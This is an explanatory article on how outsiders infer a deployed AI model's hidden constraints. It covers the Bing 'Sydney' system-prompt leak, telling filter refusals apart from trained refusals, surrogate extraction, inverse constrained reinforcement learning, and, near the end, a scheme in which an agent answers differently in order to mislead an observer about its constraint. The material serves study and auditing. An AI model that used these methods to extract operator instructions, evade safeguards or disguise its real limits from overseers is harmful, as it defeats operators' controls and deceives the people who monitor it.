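# How outsiders infer a deployed AI model's hidden constraints from its behavior

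## What a hidden constraint is and what an outsider can see

Companies that offer AI models to the public limit what those models will do. A chatbot may decline to help with a weapon, to discuss a rival's products, or to approve a payment above some amount. Users rarely get to read these limits, so they guess at them from the model's responses. A hidden constraint is a limit that a deployed model's users cannot read directly. Researchers in computer security, machine learning and auditing have all asked how much of such a limit an outsider can work out from the model's behavior alone.

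In February 2023, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to produce what looked like its confidential instructions, along with an internal code name, Sydney, according to Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023). Microsoft had opened the chatbot to a first group of users days earlier. It soon confirmed that the rules were real, the technology site BGR reported, and the company's communications director described them as "part of an evolving list of controls."

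Liu was lucky to get a text to read and to have the company confirm that it was genuine. Most outsiders have only the model's refusals to go on, and a refusal can have more than one cause.

### Where a constraint can sit

A language model generates text piece by piece, using its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are one place where a constraint can be. After the first round of training on huge amounts of text, developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better, partly to curb harmful output, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model then tends to refuse certain requests. The weights contain no written rule, so even the developer has to test the model to learn where the refusals start.

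A constraint can also sit in the system prompt, as the Sydney instructions did. The system prompt is the text an operator places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. A company that rents a model can write one without touching the weights, so it is an easy place to put a business rule. Such a rule is rather weak, though, because the model has to learn in training to give the operator's text priority and can fail to. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that the model receives the operator's text and the user's text as a single stream, and that the labels marking who wrote what are conventions the architecture doesn't enforce. The paper's audit extracted a planted secret from 296 of 363 models.

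The third place is outside the model. A safety filter, often called a guardrail, is a separate component that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. *CorrectGuard* (2026) lists OpenAI Moderation, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard among the filters for harmful content, and Meta's Prompt Guard among those for security threats. Filters usually block content, but *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes commercial filters that may also modify an answer.

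Training, a system prompt and a filter can all produce the same polite apology. A trained model apologizes because its training rewarded answers of that sort. A system prompt can ask for politeness directly. The one that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave their test models told them to refuse politely and offer help with something else, and the Bing rules called for a respectful refusal of certain jokes. With a filter, the operator can choose the message that users get. Some filters return an explicit notice. Others return an ordinary-looking reply with a generic apology, which may look just like the model's own from outside, according to *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company Mindgard's account of its research with Lancaster University. The research paper, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026), reports that professional testers often struggle to tell a filter's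 refusal from the model's own, though Hackett and Garraghan separated the two with high accuracy.

The people who run a system can easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, if they think to check. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that such a filter replaces the model's reply with a fixed refusal text. Anyone who knows that text can count the filter's blocks exactly and attribute the remaining refusals to the model. Published safety results usually still combine the two. When Zhang and colleagues separated them, one filter accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals in three test settings that would have had the same description in a table of results. The 99% setting could not arise in a running system.

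An outsider doesn't know the fixed text. A filter may also block a request before it reaches the model. The outsider then learns something about the filter, but nothing about what the model would have done without it, including whether it would have refused.

### Levels of observation

Outsiders can infer the least when they only watch, either by reading conversations that other people have posted or by recording what a system does in normal use. Researchers call such a recorded sequence a demonstration when it comes from an agent that obeys the constraint. People mostly ask for ordinary things, and if nobody in the record tried the forbidden request, the record looks the same with or without the constraint. Identifiability refers to whether the available observations single out one constraint or leave several that fit equally well.

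An outsider who can choose the inputs is much better placed than one who has only a passive record, because they can change one thing at a time and test exactly the cases that the record lacks. A query is one input and the system's response to it. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the weights or internal states. Every user of a public chatbot has it. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that the operator already offers for normal use.

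How much an outsider learns from each query depends on what the system returns. The least informative response is a bare verdict, allowed or blocked, which carries at most one bit of information. Even so, NIST lists several methods that evade classifiers using only their final labels. Withholding detail slows outsiders down, but it doesn't seem enough to stop them.

The full text of a reply gives more information, and its wording may hint at the reason for a refusal or at a similar request that would have gone through. But any reason the model states is also generated text and may not match the actual cause. Outsiders also have to classify replies before they can count refusals. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), an early audit of how refusals vary with the persona a user presents, used more than 225,000 requests, far too many to read. It used another model, GPT-4o, to label each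 reply as a refusal or not, and kept a stricter count of replies containing stock phrases such as "As an AI." The two counts can differ because a model can decline without using any of the stock phrases. Whether a reply counts as a refusal therefore depends partly on the observer's judgment.

Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the numerical scores that a language model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model answers two requests in full, but had a 1% chance of refusing the first and a 40% chance of refusing the second. An outsider who saw only the answers couldn't tell that the model came close to refusing the second request, but the scores would show it. For this reason, NIST treats an interface with log-probabilities as a richer form of access than one without them.

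Whatever the level, one observation is weak evidence. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, and an operator can rewrite a system prompt overnight. When Business Insider put Liu's exact questions to Bing, it got different answers, including a suggestion that the published rules might be fabricated. The difference could have come from chance, an unannounced change by Microsoft, or the model having made up the original list, and behavior alone could not show which.

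### Four things an outsider may obtain

"Working out a hidden constraint" can mean at least four things: learning that a constraint exists, learning what its rule says, building a surrogate (a model trained to imitate the target's observed answers), or finding a single input that escapes the constraint, which is called evasion. The distinction matters because people often prove one of these and claim another.

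Suppose an online shop's support chatbot is allowed to grant refunds of up to $100 and must refuse anything larger. Customers cannot read this rule.

A customer asks for a $180 refund and gets a polite refusal, while a friend got $40 back without trouble. After a few more attempts, the customer is fairly sure that some constraint is blocking the refund but doesn't know what it is. It could depend on the amount, the age of the order, the type of product or the customer's history of returns, since the two outcomes are consistent with any of these.

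Suppose a former employee posts the rule word for word. Readers still can't predict how the chatbot will handle two $60 claims on one order, because the rule doesn't cover that case. They also have no way past the limit. If the shop's payment software enforces the $100 cap separately, knowing about the cap won't help anyone get more. The posted rule might not even constrain the chatbot, since a model can have a rule in its system prompt and regularly fail to follow it.

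Meanwhile, a competitor has collected thousands of the chatbot's conversations and trained its own chatbot on them. This surrogate also turns down large refunds, because the original did. Nobody at the competitor knows that the limit exists, so they couldn't state it.

A customer sends a muddled message about a damaged sofa and receives $180 because the constraint failed on that input. The customer doesn't know that anything unusual happened and can't tell whether the same message would work again.

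In practice, achieving one of these things helps with the others, but doesn't guarantee them, and how much it helps is an empirical question. Recovering a chatbot's instructions doesn't show that anyone can now get around them, and a person can evade a rule without learning what it is.

### Decision boundaries, surrogates and fidelity

A classifier sorts inputs into groups, and its decision boundary is the line between the inputs it allows and the inputs it blocks. If the shop's limit depends only on the amount, the boundary is a single dollar amount. For a filter on free text, the boundary runs through the space of all possible messages, and two messages that a person would call equivalent can fall on opposite sides.

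A model's actual boundary can differ from the written rule. A chatbot told to approve claims only up to $100 might reject a $95 claim that mentions a lawyer and approve a $105 claim from a customer who describes the damage at length. Outsiders observe only the actual boundary, not the one the operator intended. If the model's answers are partly random, the same request near that boundary may be approved one time and rejected the next.

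Building a surrogate is a way of copying that line without describing it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out the general recipe. The outsider has black-box access to a target M and a budget that caps the number of queries. From inputs x₁ to x_N the outsider records the answers M(x₁) to M(x_N), then looks within some family of candidate models for the one, M′, that makes the total mismatch

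L(M′(x₁), M(x₁)) + … + L(M′(x_N), M(x_N))

as small as possible, where L measures how far apart two answers are. No term in the sum refers to a rule, which is why the competitor in the example could copy a limit unawares. The target need not be a whole chatbot, either. The *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* paper applies the idea to the filtering behavior alone, on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

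The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is correct. If the shop's chatbot wrongly rejects every claim on a gift card, a surrogate with perfect fidelity rejects them too. This helps someone studying the constraint, because the mistakes are part of the system's behavior.

Fidelity depends on the test inputs. Suppose 1,000 ordinary refund requests include 20 above the $100 limit. A surrogate that approves everything agrees with the chatbot on 980 requests, a fidelity of 98%, but has captured nothing of the constraint. On a test set with half its requests above the limit, the same surrogate scores 50%. High fidelity indicates a good copy of the boundary only if enough test inputs lie on the blocked side and near the boundary.

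### Who looks, and for what

Attackers mostly want an input that gets past the constraint. NIST has a separate category, "misuse enablement", for attempts to get around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Where the constraint sits matters to attackers because, as Hackett and Garraghan note, the techniques that work on filters can differ substantially from those that work on trained refusals. Operators also hire testers to act as attackers, and those testers need the same knowledge to check the operator's defences. Mindgard warns operators not to take a generic refusal as proof that their filter is working, since the refusal may have come from the model. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning follows directly from the fact that filter blocks and model refusals have separate causes.

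Competitors want the surrogate because a capable model costs much less to imitate than to develop. Zhao and colleagues describe continuing allegations, some of them contested, that certain developers have built models this way. They also consider carefully written system prompts to be commercial assets that a rival might want to reconstruct.

Auditors tend to look for the rules a model follows, including rules that nobody wrote down. A chatbot that refuses the same request more often for one kind of user than for another is, in a sense, following a constraint, and its developer may not know about it. *CorrectGuard* describes the body of research on filters in deployed systems, rather than in test settings, as small.

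Other outsiders include journalists, who want to know whether a published rule is genuine, and people who are simply curious. Liu told Business Insider that he had been following Microsoft's work on AI and wanted to know what was behind the new product. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who obtained a similar list of rules, had set out to test the chatbot's limits, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Both students posted screenshots on Twitter, where people with other motives could read them.

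## Inferring constraints from an agent's recorded behavior

An outsider who has only recordings of an agent can learn about its constraints from the options it passes up. If a delivery robot repeatedly takes a long route when a shorter corridor is empty, something probably keeps it out of the corridor. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) makes this kind of inference mathematically.

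In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns, by trial and error, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a lot of reward. ICRL instead starts with demonstrations from an agent that already behaves well, called the expert, and looks for a constraint that explains them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) gives the example of two bridges. The lower one is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one. An observer who knows that the expert is in a hurry, but doesn't know about the lion, can still conclude that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

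The researchers who built the field had cooperative uses in mind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists driving, robotics, healthcare and sports analytics as applications. A driver who leaves extra room behind a truck isn't hiding the rule, though they might struggle to write it down, and the engineer who infers it wants a self-driving car to follow it. Some assumptions that are reasonable for the driver seem doubtful when an outsider studies a company's chatbot.

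### Rewards, costs and thresholds

Most ICRL work uses a model called a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the environment then moves it to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action, and researchers call them the dynamics. Every pair of state and action has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), and there is a threshold ε on the total cost. The agent looks for the policy that

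maximizes E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over everything random, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The observer sees the states and actions and knows r, but has to infer c.

Because costs are never negative, the agent can never take an action with a positive cost if ε is 0, and the constraint is hard. If ε is above 0, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes incur a high cost as long as the average stays within the threshold. For the online shop's chatbot, "never refund more than $100" is a hard constraint and "keep refunds below $500 a day on average" is a soft one. A single recorded refund of $180 refutes the hard constraint, but an observer needs many days of records to test the soft one, because it allows an occasional day with $800 of refunds.

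*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) does not distinguish between what an agent must not do and what it can't do. It describes a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit may rule out speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². The paper counts both as constraints. This makes sense for planning a drive, but less sense for finding out what a company has forbidden its chatbot to do.

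### Guessing a constraint and checking it

ICRL usually finds c by alternating between working out the best policy under the current guess at c and revising that guess. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with an agent on a grid. With no constraint, the best policy goes straight from start to goal. The expert didn't go that way, so the algorithm marks part of the straight path as off limits and works out the best policy again. The new policy takes another path that the expert avoided, so the algorithm marks part of that path too, and repeats the process until the policy moves as the expert did. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the loop stops when the measured difference between the policy's data and the expert's drops to a preset tolerance.

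Each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which is slow. The observer usually also needs a simulator or access to the real environment to run the policy.

### Choosing the most likely constraint

The algorithm needs some way to decide which part of a path to rule out. Scobee and Sastry choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that the expert is good but imperfect, so that the probability of a path ξ rises exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

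P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z if the constraint allows ξ, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all allowed paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the expert picks good paths. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best path.

A constraint removes paths from the sum Z, so Z shrinks and each remaining path becomes more probable. The best constraint removes the paths with the greatest total probability without removing any that the expert took. Checking every combination of constraints would take far too long, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations.

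Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a shelf. A short corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, connects the two, and so does a longer corridor of six cells. Each move costs the robot one point, so the short route is worth −5 and the long route −7. The recordings show the robot taking the long route. With β = 1 and no constraint, and ignoring routes that double back, the probability of that is

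e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.12.

Without a constraint, three long trips would have a probability of about 0.0017. If at least one cell of the short corridor is off limits, the long route is the only one available, so its probability is 1. Three long trips therefore favor a constraint by about 590 to 1.

Four cells have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonempty subsets, and each one blocks the corridor. All 15 give the recordings a probability of exactly 1, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish between them.

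A new recording shows the robot on a different errand, fetching tape from a storeroom that opens off cell B. It crosses A and B on the way, so those two cells are allowed. The forbidden cells must be C, D or both, which leaves three possible sets. More trips down the long corridor would not narrow these down. An errand that crossed C would leave D as the only candidate, but someone who only watches can't send the robot on one.

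Adding constraints one at a time works on a small grid. It doesn't work for a robot whose joints can take any angle, because there are infinitely many states to go through. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number near 1 if an action is allowed in a state and near 0 if it isn't. The score of a whole path is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single prohibited step is enough to rule the path out. Training changes the network in the direction

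(average of ∇log ζ over the expert's paths) − (average of ∇log ζ over the current policy's paths),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The expert's average pushes up the scores of things the expert did, and the policy's average pushes down the scores of things the policy does. Where the two behave alike, the terms should cancel, so the network learns only from the differences. In practice the overlap can slow training and lead the network to misclassify safe states, as the survey by Liu and colleagues notes.

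A network that ruled out everything the expert never did would also fit the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that pushes scores toward 1, so that the network prohibits as little as possible. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's method, theirs doesn't need a formula for the dynamics, but it still has to run the policy in a simulator.

### Keeping track of the alternatives

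Maximum likelihood methods return one constraint even when many fit equally well. Bayesian methods instead assign a probability to each candidate. The survey describes an algorithm by Papadimitriou and colleagues that samples possible sets of prohibited states, computes how likely the demonstrations would be under each set, and updates a probability distribution over the sets.

In the warehouse, if all 16 subsets are equally likely at the start, each cell has a 50% chance of being off limits. After the three long trips, that chance is about 53%, because each cell belongs to 8 of the 15 sets that fit. The observer is now almost certain that the corridor is blocked, but has learned very little about where. After the storeroom errand, the chance falls to zero for A and B and rises to two thirds for each of C and D.

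Sampling whole sets is impractical when the states are continuous. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) train a network to output a probability distribution over how permissible each action is in each state, a method they call variational ICRL. A wide distribution indicates that the demonstrations contain little information about that action.

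According to the survey, the method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user pick a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the real one. It can also help the user decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. Erring on the strict side is sensible for someone who plans to obey the constraint, but it could mislead someone who wants to know exactly what a chatbot refuses, because the chatbot might do many of the things the estimate rules out.

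### Why the recordings don't settle the question

The warehouse is a small case of a general identifiability problem, which is why researchers call ICRL ill-posed. Cells away from the route make the ambiguity much worse. If the building has ten other cells that the robot has no reason to visit, each could be off limits or not without affecting the recordings, so the 15 possibilities become 15 × 2¹⁰ = 15,360.

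Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which actions the demonstrations are informative about. Any action the expert takes is compatible with the constraint. If the expert avoids an action that would have earned it more, the constraint must have stopped it. If the avoided action wouldn't have earned it more, no constraint is needed to explain the choice, so the method leaves that action out of the constraint. The method can therefore detect a constraint only if it stops the expert from doing something it would otherwise have done.

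This inference depends on knowing the agent's reward. The robot might take the long corridor because its owner rewards it for saving wear on its wheels and the floor there is smoother. An observer who didn't know this could mistake the preference for a constraint. When the reward is unknown as well, many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same recordings. ICRL methods generally assume a known reward for this reason, and the survey describes the assumption as a simplification made for identifiability.

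Even with a known reward, a prohibition can look the same as a strong dislike. In the survey's example, with numbers added here, a direct path through a certain state earns 10, a detour around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. The state may be off limits, or entering it may carry a penalty of 1.5, which would leave the direct path worth 8.5. If the detour later earns only 8, an agent that faces a penalty will go through the state, but an agent that faces a prohibition still won't. Recordings from before the change fit both explanations equally well. A chatbot's refusals could be ambiguous in the same way, which matters to anyone who wonders whether a better reason would get a different answer.

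Researchers mostly handle the remaining ambiguity by preferring the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. In the warehouse, this rules out constraints on the ten irrelevant cells. It also cuts the 15 sets to the 4 that contain a single cell, or the 3 sets to 2. But nothing in the recordings supports the preference. If the owner has closed both C and D, the smallest set will be wrong. Something similar happened in two of the four small grids that Yue and colleagues used in their experiments. The inferred constraint never fully matched the real one, because some prohibited cells made no difference to the expert's best route.

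The survey also describes the opposite approach, a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats any behavior as unsafe unless it is a mixture of the demonstrated behaviors. The method doesn't require knowing the reward, but it can rule out a lot of harmless behavior.

Variety in the demonstrations helps more than quantity. The storeroom errand was informative because the robot had a different goal. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses several tasks, each with its own known reward, to infer what the expert avoids.

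### How well the methods work

For their benchmark, Liu, Luo and colleagues added constraints to simulated environments, trained experts that knew those constraints, and recorded their behavior. This made it possible to check whether an inferred constraint was right, which recordings of real drivers don't allow because nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers follow. Five of the environments are robot control tasks in which the robot must not go past a certain point. Two simulate highway driving, using traffic recorded on German roads, with either a speed limit of 40 m/s or a minimum distance of 20 m to other cars. Each method inferred a constraint from the recordings and trained a policy to obey it. The table gives the rate at which that policy broke the real constraint over 100 test runs, for a maximum-likelihood method and for the variational one.

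| Environment | Maximum likelihood | Variational |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% |

Keeping track of the alternatives seems to help, since the variational method did better in six of the seven environments. The failure rates are still high, given that each constraint amounts to a single number and the observer knows the reward and has a simulator. The violation rate is also a rather indirect measure of whether a method found the right rule. A third method had the lowest rates on the highway, 14% and 19%, but it drove much worse.

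Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on experts that sometimes break the constraint, using sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the paths contained a violation. All the methods got worse as the share rose. The maximum-likelihood method held up best, though its performance fell sharply at 80%. This is a practical concern for studying language models, which may follow their own rules only most of the time.

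Trial and error can be dangerous with a real robot, so some recent work avoids it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only recordings of an expert that obeys the constraint. They first fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings. Then they slightly vary the actions in short stretches of the expert's behavior and use the model to predict what would have happened. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert did, it probably breaks the constraint, since the expert would otherwise have done it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds exactly if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are correct. The higher-reward variations then serve as examples of violations.

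They tested the method on four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles and directly measured how well the inferred prohibited regions matched the real ones. The score was the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The new method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings, although the earlier method also had recordings that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained on the new method's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained on the earlier method's.

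Zhang and colleagues also tried an easier problem, in which the observer already knows the form of the rule and only has to find one number. From a single recorded path, they estimated one robot's limit of −3.0 as −2.98. For another robot with the same limit, they estimated −2.05, apparently because its recorded path was further from optimal. An outsider who can guess the form of a rule, for example that a refund cap is a single dollar amount, has a much easier problem.

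The method of Zhang and colleagues still relies mainly on a known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume that the reward is known or that all the demonstrations come from one type of expert. It groups the recorded paths by similar preferences, and infers a reward for each group and one constraint that all the groups share.

### How much data it takes

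Yue and colleagues also asked how many observations are enough. Because many constraints may fit, they don't try to find a single correct one. Their goal is to recover the whole set of constraints that fit, to within an error of ε_K. (This ε_K is a measure of accuracy and has nothing to do with the threshold ε on costs.) They prove that, with high probability, one of their exploration strategies gets there with a number of samples n that satisfies

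n ≤ Õ( σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² · ε_K²) ).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Õ means that the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound. The factor σ grows as the smallest difference in reward between the expert's action and an alternative shrinks, because an expert that gives up very little reward by obeying a constraint leaves very little evidence of the constraint. A second strategy concentrates on policies that could plausibly be the best. Its bound is never worse, and it needed the fewest samples of the six strategies that Yue and colleagues compared on small grids.

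A grid with 100 cells and four possible moves has S · A = 400. For a chatbot, the state is the whole conversation so far. Even with only 1,000 words and conversations of exactly 20 words, there would be 10⁶⁰ states, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a chatbot. The task may still be feasible, because the formula is an upper limit for one approach, which learns about every state separately, and Yue and colleagues leave lower limits to future work. A method that generalizes from one conversation to similar ones might need far fewer samples. The theorem also assumes that the observer can do more than watch the expert. It can move around the environment and see what the expert would do in each state it visits.

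### An adversary watching a deployed system

ICRL treats a missed opportunity as a sign of a prohibition, so it works only if the agent rarely misses opportunities for other reasons. Language models often do. A chatbot may fail to give a refund because it misread the message or because its output is partly random. In the warehouse, a less reliable robot with β = 0.1 would take the long route 45% of the time even with no constraint. Three long trips would then favor a constraint by only about 11 to 1, compared with 590 to 1 for the more reliable robot. An adversary doesn't know β for someone else's chatbot, and β may vary by topic.

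The assumption that the reward is known is probably the hardest to defend. A delivery robot's purpose is clear enough, but a shop's chatbot might be there to please customers or to save the shop money. If it is meant to please customers, turning down a $180 refund gives up reward and so suggests a rule, but a chatbot meant to save money would turn the refund down without any rule. The adversary would have to learn the reward and the constraint together, and Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that this greatly increases the ambiguity. One approach they describe finds a unique constraint, but only by assuming that reward and constraint are both weighted sums of known features, and nobody outside the shop has a list of those features.

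Dynamics are less of an obstacle, at least for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because there is little to predict after it replies. In longer exchanges, the adversary would need to predict how customers respond, perhaps with another language model. Information that the chatbot has and the adversary doesn't is a harder problem. If the shop's system looks up each customer's history of returns, two conversations that look identical from outside can be in different states, and the chatbot's behavior may seem inconsistent when it isn't. The operator can also change the rule partway through the recordings. Most ICRL methods assume a fixed constraint, and the survey lists changing constraints as an open problem.

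ICRL has to infer a driver's constraints from what the driver leaves undone, because drivers never announce that a maneuver is off limits. Chatbots refuse requests openly, which gives an adversary more direct evidence than an engineer who studies drivers has. Each refusal in a log points to a request that may cross some limit, so an adversary with refusals to study may have little need for ICRL. Anyone who can send messages can also look for more refusals, though that is a different problem from learning from recordings.

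Inference also depends on whether the observer can see what the agent would have done without the constraint. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that carry furniture together, where one robot knows about an obstacle and the other doesn't. Each robot has a safety filter that changes its planned movement as little as possible to avoid a collision. The direction of the change shows the direction of the obstacle, and an equation with exactly one positive solution gives the distance. If the filter is active and the observer sees both the planned and the corrected movement, a single observation is enough to locate the obstacle. The observer must also know the obstacle's shape and size and how the filter works, which is a fair assumption for teammates. Chatbot users can't make the same comparison because they see only the filtered output.

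### Recovering a language model's training goals

The survey lists constraint inference for language models as an open question, with the aim of making models safer. The closest experiments so far use inverse reinforcement learning, an older method related to ICRL that infers the reward from behavior and assumes no hidden constraint. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to language models of several sizes that had been further trained to produce less toxic text. At best, the recovered rewards predicted human preferences correctly about 80% of the time. They also used recovered rewards to train new models, which performed at least as well on toxicity tests as models trained the original way.

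They also ran into the long-standing problem of non-identifiability, because different reward functions can account for the same behavior. Scobee and Sastry point out that any policy is optimal for a reward that is always zero. Less trivially, adding five points to the reward for every possible reply to a given prompt does not change how the replies rank, so no amount of output would reveal the difference. A recovered reward can therefore be useful, possibly even to an attacker, without being the one the developers used.

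Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the models were trained to avoid toxicity, so they could choose suitable data and check their results against that goal. An outsider studying a commercial model would have to guess which goals to look for and would have nothing to check the answer against.

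## Inferring a limit by choosing the tests, and hiding it by answering differently

Most ICRL methods require the agent's reward, which an outsider rarely knows. An outsider who can set the agent's goal avoids this problem. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) study an adversary who gives an agent a series of goals, watches what it does for each one, and infers its constraint. They also show how the agent can mislead the adversary by responding slightly differently than it otherwise would. Their example is a military radar, and their mathematics comes from consumer economics.

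### What a shopper's choices reveal

Economists can't directly observe a shopper's preferences, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from prices and purchases, an approach now known as revealed preference. A shopper who buys coffee when tea would have cost less presumably prefers coffee. If the same shopper buys tea the next week, when coffee would have cost less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

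Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles of them, are the only obstacle. If a finite record of purchases has none, then some fixed set of preferences explains the whole record. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the theorem as a set of inequalities. Let pₖ be the list of prices at time k and xₖ the list of quantities that the shopper bought. Preferences that explain the record exist exactly when there are numbers vₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of times s and k,

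vₛ − vₖ ≤ λₖ pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ).

vₖ is the value of purchase k to the shopper, and λₖ is the value of one more dollar at time k. The product pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ) is how much more purchase s would have cost at time k's prices. Another purchase can therefore be better than the one the shopper made only if it would have cost more. A computer can check this quickly, since 100 purchases give about 10,000 linear inequalities in 200 unknowns.

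The inequalities usually have many solutions, and each gives a different account of what the shopper values. Krishnamurthy therefore treats the whole set as the answer and uses it to predict a range of future choices.

### Reconstructing a hidden budget

An economist knows the shopper's budget and infers the preferences. The adversary in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* already knows the preferences, having set them, and infers the budget. In test k, the agent picks the option x that maximizes a goal uₖ(x) subject to g(x) ≤ bₖ, where g is a hidden cost and bₖ is the budget for that test. Pattanayak and colleagues prove that some increasing cost function explains the agent's choices exactly when there are numbers gₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of tests,

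gₛ − gₖ ≥ λₖ (uₖ(xₛ) − uₖ(xₖ)).

If the agent's choice in test s would have served goal k better than its actual choice in test k, the choice in test s must have used more of whatever the limit restricts. Otherwise the agent would have chosen it in test k too.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot can compensate customers with cash, store credit or both. It asks each customer how much a dollar of credit is worth to them, then offers the package they would value most. Under a hidden limit, the cash plus half the credit can't exceed $100. A competitor poses as two customers. The first values a dollar of credit at 40 cents, and the chatbot offers $100 in cash. The second values it at 80 cents, and the chatbot offers $200 in credit, which is worth $160 to that customer.

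Each offer rules out every package the customer would have preferred. A package of $90 in cash and $50 in credit would have been worth $110 to the first customer, more than what they got, so it must be over the limit. But $50 in cash and $110 in credit would have been worth $94 to the first customer and $138 to the second, less than what each of them got. The competitor therefore can't tell that this package, which would cost the shop $105, is also forbidden.

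The best reconstruction that the adversary can hope for is

ĝ(x) = the largest, over all tests k, of bₖ + λₖ (uₖ(x) − uₖ(xₖ)).

This function is an envelope that equals the true cost at each observed choice but can be wrong between them. If the true cost is convex and the goals are concave, as economists usually assume, the envelope never overstates the cost, so any error makes the adversary think the agent is allowed to do more than it is. In the example, the envelope correctly gives a cost of $100 for both offers, but it gives $94 for the package that really costs $105. The error depends heavily on the choice of tests. A customer who valued credit at exactly 50 cents would rule out every forbidden package with a single test.

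Even well-chosen tests can't reveal everything about a constraint. The adversary can't learn its units, because doubling both the cost and the budget doesn't change the agent's behavior. The method also reconstructs only increasing convex functions that differ between tests only by a constant, and Pattanayak and colleagues note that it can't identify any other kind of constraint. In a longer paper on radar, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) call the problem non-identifiable when several hidden constraints apply at once. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying a chatbot, which may have separate rules about amounts, products and customers with many returns.

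### Making the true constraint fit badly

An agent that always makes its best choice gives the adversary data that its true constraint fits comfortably. Pattanayak and colleagues measure this with a margin: the amount of slack in the tightest inequality when the true constraint is put into it. A constraint with a large margin is well inside the set of candidates, so an adversary who has to pick one candidate is more likely to pick something close to it. The masking scheme changes the agent's choices so that

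new margin ≤ (1 − η) × old margin,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent's designer picks. At η = 0 the agent behaves normally. At η = 0.9 the margin is at most a tenth of what it was. At η = 1 there is no margin left, and the true constraint is at the very edge of the set or outside it.

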